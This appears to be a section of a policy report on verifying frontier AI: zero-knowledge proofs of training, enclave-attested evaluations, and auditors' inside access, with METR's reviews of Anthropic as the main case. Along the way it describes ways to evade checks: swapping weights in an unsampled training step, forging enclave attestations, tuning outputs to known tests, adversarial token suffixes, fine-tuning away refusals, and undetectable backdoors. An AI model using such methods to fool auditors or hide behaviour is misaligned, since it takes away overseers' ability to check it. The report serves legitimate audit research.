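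### Spot checks on a whole training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a five-stage method for checking the training itself at the scale of the largest models. The developer would keep a record that it could not alter later, and would prove only the parts that an auditor picked at random.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of the training procedure. The specification stays private, which protects the method as well as the weights. The developer puts the data and weights into Merkle trees. To build each tree, it hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It can later show that an item belongs to the tree by revealing one hash per level, or about 30 for a billion items.

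As a first step, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer then runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to code that really runs.

At every training step, the developer publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate results in each layer. A chain links these hashes, so changing an old one would change all the later ones.

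A developer could still invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. To catch this, the auditor attaches a device to the network cables between the machines. The device makes its own hashes of the data passing through, and the developer's record has to match them.

**Random challenges.** The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only when the record is frozen. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer must justify. For a chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

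As in the three-colouring protocol, the developer must commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor will check. For a large matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

The proofs also check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform, whereas FlashProve and zkLLMPoT check a whole-number version of the model. The main drawback is that the developer must therefore keep all additions in a fixed order, which ordinary training software does not do.

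Sampling is much weaker against rare cheating. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, a developer who cheats in 1% of the steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection, but one who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. One step may be enough, since the developer could use it to swap in the weights of a model trained elsewhere and then continue honestly.

Proving every step would close this gap, but it would be expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step costs about $14,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters). Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training. The mixture of challenges they recommend would cost about $326,000, mostly for checks on small parts of a step.

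### Two to ten per cent, or 500,000 times

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% overhead to training, but nobody has measured this for a complete system. They measured the overhead of keeping additions in a fixed order, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. It ranged from 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192. For the hashing, they assume 0.5% to 1.5%, although their trial version added 1.6% to 3.3%. They expect more overhead for models that split each layer across several chips, until someone writes faster software for that case.

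They contrast their figure with an overhead of about 500,000 times, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The 500,000 figure is a rough estimate for inference, not training. Baker and colleagues took the 803 seconds that zkLLM needs for a proof about a 13-billion-parameter model and assumed that the proof covered one token. Ordinary software produced 668 tokens a second from the same model on the same type of chip, so the estimated overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000 times.

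But Xia and colleagues state that zkLLM's 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds each, so the same calculation gives a factor of about 260. The fair figure is far below 500,000 but higher than 260, because zkLLM's proof covers a single pass over a whole text, and ordinary software reads a text much faster than it writes one.

The two estimates also describe different kinds of checking. The larger one is for proving every calculation, while the smaller one is for keeping records and proving a sample. The measured factor of about 1,000 for zkLoRA is a better guide to the overhead of proving an entire training step. The new proposal reduces the overhead mostly by leaving nearly all the steps unproved.

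### What the design leaves out

The proposal covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and only dense models, which use all their weights on every token. It omits mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, where the choice of experts depends on the data and the record would have to include that choice. This is a serious gap because several of the largest models with public weights use this design.

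It also omits reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. These training data don't yet exist when the developer makes its commitment, so a proof would have to cover how the model produced each answer and how the developer scored it. Developers use this stage to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, reason at length and act as agents, so it shapes much of the behaviour that a safety auditor cares about.

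The proposal also omits training spread over several sites, as well as traffic between chips inside one machine, which the auditor's device cannot see. The proposed remedy for that traffic is secure hardware on the chips themselves.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

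Chips also occasionally make mistakes without reporting them. A training run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and even one looks the same as tampering. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, as an honest country could in the warhead tests.

### Claims that suit this route

The amount of computing used in training is the most promising claim. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and regulators rely on developers to report the figure. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold would have to hide extra work, and each way of doing so leaves a large trace:

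- A larger model than declared has weights that do not fit the committed tree.
- Extra training steps produce extra messages on the network, which the auditor can count.
- Extra data are missing from the committed dataset. If the developer used ten times as much data as it declared, two random checks would expose this 99% of the time. If it used twice as much, seven checks would be enough.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The checks cannot detect training on machines the auditor does not know about, so the total also depends on knowing where the developer's chips are.

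A developer could also prove that it excluded certain data, such as copyrighted books or papers on dangerous viruses. One method is to run a public classifier on random items from the committed dataset. If it flags none of 3,000 items, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.1% of the whole dataset. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, that could still be almost 10 million documents. Comparing every document with a list of forbidden ones would be more thorough, but it would miss paraphrases. With either method, the single-step swap described above would still bring in whatever the other model had learned.

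A proof of training also suits claims about the procedure, for example that the developer added the noise that differential privacy requires. Once this is proved, the privacy guarantee follows from the theorem.

### Why a known recipe is not enough

For most properties, no such theorem exists. The rules of Hex are enough to prove who wins. A training recipe, together with its data and random numbers, determines the finished model, but nobody knows how to deduce from the recipe whether that model will lie, help with a cyberattack or behave differently when it detects a test. Even developers, who know their own recipes completely, still have to test the finished models.

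Excluding dangerous material from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't know it, because the model may work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. If someone has planted misleading examples in the dataset, a model trained faithfully on it will learn from them, and the proof will still be valid.

Even differential privacy can make a model worse in other respects. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a standard trivia test, while a Gemma model of the same size trained without differential privacy answered 40%. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also leads models to state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the originals.

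On AI topics, the original articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an ε of 8. The figure was 32.9% before any training on the articles. The added noise seems to spread the model's probabilities over more next words, including wrong ones. A hospital model trained this way could protect every patient's record as promised and still give more wrong answers about patients' treatment.

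## The case for secure hardware that vouches for a test

Developers still have to test their finished models, but secure hardware may let outsiders trust the results without a cryptographic proof. The developer and the auditor load the model and the test into a protected chip that neither can see into. The chip runs the test, releases the score and signs a statement of what it ran. Supporters say this adds little overhead to running the test and hides the auditor's questions as well as the developer's weights.

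A cryptographic proof of a test score lets the developer see the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google compare the result to a perfect mark from a student who has seen the exam paper. They argue that outside testing used to mean that either the auditor risked exposing the questions or the developer risked exposing the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes the same argument and finds that existing methods protect the auditor's secrets particularly badly.

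### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a chip that runs code the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. At start-up, it creates a temporary key that never leaves the chip and uses it to encrypt its memory, so the owner sees only scrambled data.

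The developer and the auditor also need to know which program is running inside the enclave. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it. The chip then signs the hashes to produce a statement called an attestation.

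Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what each party should check before sending any secrets:

1. The signature matches a certificate from the chip maker.
2. The attestation contains a random number that the party has just supplied, so it cannot be a copy of an old one.
3. The hashes match the software that the party expects. Anyone can work out the right hashes by building the software from its public source code, as long as every build produces exactly the same file.

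The attestation also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. Each party uses this key to encrypt data so that only that enclave can read it.

A valid attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. Even a program that copied the weights to the internet could have one. Someone therefore has to read the source code and remove features such as remote login, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed its hash.

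### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2025), describes how to use enclaves for a whole audit. The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the questions and the code that will mark the answers.

If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can have it compressed in a way that outsiders can check. An enclave receives the encrypted weights, stores each one with fewer bits and sends the smaller model back encrypted. It also publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions, which shows that the smaller model came from the larger one.

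For the audit, both sides check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which isolates both sides' code from the rest of the system. It releases only one overall result, which protects the developer if the auditor's marking code is written to extract the weights. A score out of 500 carries less than nine bits of information, while even a compressed model with 8 billion parameters contains more than 30 billion bits.

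The enclave then signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code. It posts the statement to a public log, where the model's hash serves as a commitment to the weights.

Users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. Another enclave fetches the statements from the log, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. The user checks this enclave's attestation and sends it an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A user who received a harmful reply could show that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

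### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that might draw out toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors (CPUs) without an enclave, and on a GPU with a 16-bit version of the model.

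| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the enclave, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for CPUs without an enclave ($2.61, compared with $0.12 for GPUs).

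The protection accounts for very little of this gap. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave half its cores outside the enclave. Most of the remaining gap comes from using CPUs, since Nitro Enclaves cannot use a GPU. The team also had to compress the model because memory was limited.

The compression matters because the protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model and serve the 16-bit one. The 16-bit model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the compressed one in the enclave, so a score for one is only a rough guide to the other. The compressed model's accuracy also varied by four points between the three CPU set-ups because its output was partly random, and an attestation is valid even if the score it covers was lucky.

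### Confidential GPUs in 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference, and noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model. Neither limit still applies. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the GPU and encrypts data travelling to and from it. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that this mode slowed H100 chips by 4% to 8%, and by less for large batches and long inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

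*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the B200, a later chip, with confidential mode on and off in the same machine. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower in confidential mode on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

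These figures depend on well-configured software. Standard software was often 30% to 40% slower in confidential mode, mostly because the CPU sends work to a GPU as many small instructions, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions for each round of output tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. The remaining delay comes mainly from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why eight chips lose more speed than four.

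Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and took the security as given. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, also found a small overhead on older chips.

At these speeds, an attested test costs far less than a proven one. FlashProve's proofs for a 10,000-question test cost just over $100. Running the test takes about 20 minutes of GPU time, so at the same rental price, a confidential GPU with a 5% overhead could run the test for about $1.40, excluding setup time.

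Confidential GPUs can also run the model that customers use, with its usual floating-point arithmetic and random choice of words. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, but Asad and Grunseid ran prompts of 32,000 tokens with no measurable loss of speed. Agents are harder to test, because secrets could leave the enclave if the agent had access to the real internet. The auditor would have to put simulated websites and tools inside the enclave.

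The same hardware could attest to a training run. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed training on eight B200 GPUs by 10% to 13%, but they did not measure training across several machines, which the largest models need. By contrast, proving a single fine-tuning step with zkLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

### The first tests with real secrets on both sides

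*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In place of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes. Transferring the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

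In August 2026, Google announced the first such test of a commercial model. The company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on an H100 and answered private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

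The program that runs the model and the evaluator's marking code can also contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. The enclave allows the hidden parts to use only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two matrices, none of which can send data out. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what it computes. FlashProve, by contrast, requires the developer to reveal the model's whole architecture.

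The weakness of this pilot is that Google owned both the model and the data centre. An enclave is supposed to protect its contents from the machine's owner, and here the evaluators were hiding their questions from that owner.

### Trust in mathematics and trust in a chip maker

Forging a cryptographic proof would require breaking a hash function or finding a bug in the verifier, no matter who owns the computer that produced the proof or what they do to it. But an attestation is a signature, so anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign false attestations that look exactly like genuine ones.

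The parties must therefore trust the chip maker to protect its certification keys and each chip's secrets. They must also trust the chip's lowest layer of software, which is closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues argue that the chip maker and the cloud provider would have to collude to cheat, so a user who thinks this unlikely can put a lot of trust in an enclave.

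In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to current Intel and AMD servers to forge attestations. SecurityWeek reported that these included attestations for Nvidia's GPUs. This weakens the argument about collusion, because a cloud provider has physical access to its own machines and may not need the chip maker's help.

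A broken enclave can also do more damage than a flawed proof system. With a cryptographic proof, the weights stay on the developer's computers, so a forger could make a false claim but not steal the model. An enclave holds both the weights and the questions, so someone who breaks into it may be able to read them and falsify the score.

### The makers' response and the proposed remedies

The chip makers say their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position. According to The Hacker News (2025), nobody is known to have used the attack outside the laboratory, and the researchers recommended software defences that would probably be expensive. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different physical attack that the company also considers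 out of scope.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that makers now design enclaves for cloud data centres and assume that guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the machines. But an attestation shows only what code a chip is running, not whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or somebody's basement.

One remedy is to make the location part of the evidence. In Intel's scheme, a cloud provider signs a list of the machines it owns, and each attestation includes the machine's identity so that users can check it against the list. This is simple, but it doesn't check the software that manages the machine, which an attacker might also exploit. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) introduced an alternative, DCEA, which checks that software too, using a second security chip that the data centre's owner vouches for, but it takes more work to install. Google already has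 a public register of its machines, which Flashbots uses in its verification software, but the register doesn't cover other providers' machines.

Both schemes depend on the provider's records. If a dishonest employee took a listed machine out of the building, it would still pass until the provider updated the list or the list's signature expired. Guards also can't stop remote attacks, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that researchers had forged attestations on AMD chips without physical access.

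The more basic difficulty for an AI audit is deciding whose guards to trust. In the Google pilot, a location check would have confirmed that the machine was in a Google data centre, which would not reassure an evaluator who distrusted Google. Moving the test to a neutral company's building would solve that problem, but the developer would then have to send its weights to a place where someone else could tamper with the machine. The two sides could guard the machine together, as arms inspectors and their hosts would guard a reference warhead, but this would add to the cost of every test.

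Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on hardware from several makers. This makes a score harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three technologies, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking all three, which is needed to forge matching scores, but about a 14% chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to steal the weights. The failures may not be independent, since TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia at once. Running the test three times also triples the cost, although this matters little when one run costs a dollar or two.

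Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach eventually want chips that outsiders can inspect and that generate their own root keys from tiny physical irregularities, so that users need not trust the maker as much. Such chips are still a research project.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including ways to verify them. Companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of these mechanisms, but Ansari rated none as adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. A company that tampered with a chip to pass an audit would risk prosecution and exposure by its own staff, while a government cheating on a treaty could order its engineers to do the work and keep inspectors out of the building.

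## The case for letting auditors see inside

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware certify the result of a calculation the two sides chose in advance. Supporters of inside access think no such calculation can settle whether a model is safe. They believe people have to judge safety by weighing many kinds of evidence, as an accountant does with a company's books. They therefore want someone independent to examine both the model and the company that runs it, and report the conclusions to everyone else.

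A certified test score would strengthen only a small part of the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim draws on experience with earlier models, adversarial training experiments, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the finished ones. Other claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring models at work inside the company. A test score would add nothing to the seventh claim, which is that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

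### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. When Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reviewed the field, outside auditors of the leading private models had little more than this. They set out what further access would add:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this makes possible |
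|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model, but not copy the weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal activity, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Examine and change everything in the model | The same, plus copying the weights |
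| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |

White-box access makes attacks much more efficient. Adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a request can make a model misbehave. With a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2 million ways to change one token. A black-box auditor has to try these changes one query at a time. An auditor who can compute gradients can roughly estimate the effects of all 2 million from a single backward pass, then test the most promising few hundred. Withstanding this stronger attack is also better evidence that a model is robust.

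Fine-tuning shows what a model could do if somebody removed its restraints. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to. The auditor can train away the refusals, as a thief would with stolen weights, and see what the model then produces.

With black-box access, an auditor also cannot study the parts of a product separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

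In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. An auditor learns very little from reading a neural network's code because the weights determine most of what the network does, so there is reason to let auditors work with the weights.

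De facto white-box access is the most useful row of the table for a developer with secret weights. It allows every technique in the white-box row except copying, so a developer can let an auditor inspect a model without handing it over. Casper and colleagues suggest providing it through a restricted software interface or in a guarded research room, backed by legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. Secure hardware can also provide it. With any of these, somebody has to limit what leaves the system, because an auditor who could run any procedure and take away all its output could print the weights.

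### Auditing the company

A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Staff may misuse it, thieves may take it from a badly protected server, or managers may ignore a warning. A test of the public product would not detect any of this, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. Depending on the audit, they would interview staff and inspect the inside of the models, the training process, and records of how the company uses its chips and makes safety decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

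The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, for advanced AI in general. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

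An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. This is similar to the guarantee that soundness gives a cryptographic proof. At lower levels, which lack such a guarantee, a company might get away with showing its auditors doctored records, although it would take a large legal risk and many employees would have to keep quiet.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change. A commitment to the weights enforces this when the model changes, but not when a company dissolves its security team.

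Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their proposals for keeping auditors independent would also restrict those organisations. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a new body would supervise auditors, as an existing body does for financial auditors in the United States.

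### METR's earlier reviews

METR, a non-profit that assesses the most capable AI models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its experience with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what inside access achieves, because the access grew in stages.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

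METR also tried a broader approach that spring, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before answering. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the information the companies kept out of it was not important to METR's conclusions.

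A later review, published on 20 October, shows how much an outsider can learn from documents alone. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or vetoed it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

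Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even this limited access changed their view, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

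### Desks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to alignment colleagues. It compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners, who have offices inside the largest banks they supervise.

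Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The evaluators are supposed to see this material on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Under the announced terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. According to Syzov, these include customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. However, EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of these categories.

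### The November assessment

By then, METR was already well into a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI doing the research. Faster improvement matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

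METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This estimate is based mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

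METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this.

Access to the private report also corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate but misleading about how close the company was to an important threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*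 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after that review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public cannot examine it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

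For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. Under the earlier, more limited arrangement, it had removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but it also made more of the argument depend on information the company did not want competitors to know.

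### A verdict without the evidence

Readers of the November assessment are like people who are told that a player has a winning strategy but never see it. With Hex, people can check Nash's proof that the strategy exists. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can calculate a cheating prover's chance of success. These readers can do neither, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. In this respect an audit resembles the record of the three-colouring protocol, which convinces only the verifier.

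An audit also depends more on judgement than checking a proof does. Two verifiers who run the same check on the same proof get the same answer. METR, by contrast, says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about them. Brinsa describes the estimate of a twofold speed-up as the judgement of most of the METR staff involved, which suggests it was not unanimous. Another team with the same access might have published a different number.

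Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee for business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full assessment. He gave the company until 4 December to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the full assessment or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

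Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. His argument is strong because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and METR's staff had already read the same material without passing it on. However, every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and the committee would need expert help with evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

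Cryptography could help here, though it cannot replace the auditor's judgement. If METR published a cryptographic commitment to the full assessment, anyone who later received a copy, whether a committee, a court or a second auditor, could confirm that nobody had changed it since.

### How independent the auditor is

Since so much depends on the auditor, it matters who pays it and who can deny it access. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no fee for the November assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR states that the companies it works with have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. An evaluator might worry about losing these if it published a harsh verdict. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are evidence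 that it has not been timid so far, but they do not show what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model had to be withdrawn.

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its recent work goes much further, but it still takes place with the company's consent, and a company can refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute that tests AI systems. White's letter describes continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute, but the episode shows that Anthropic can choose which models outsiders see.

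One partial remedy is to use several evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has warned that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the weights. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

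### What the weights can show

Even an independent auditor with full access to the weights might miss a dangerous model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, and three colleagues proved that whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a secret trigger that changes the network's answers. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights and training data will reveal the trigger.

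The theorem does not cover large language models, but no known method is guaranteed to find every such trigger in one. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that inside access is enough when the developer is the suspect. A proof of training would protect better against this attack if it also showed that the developer had not chosen the random numbers, as a proof of differentially private training must show.

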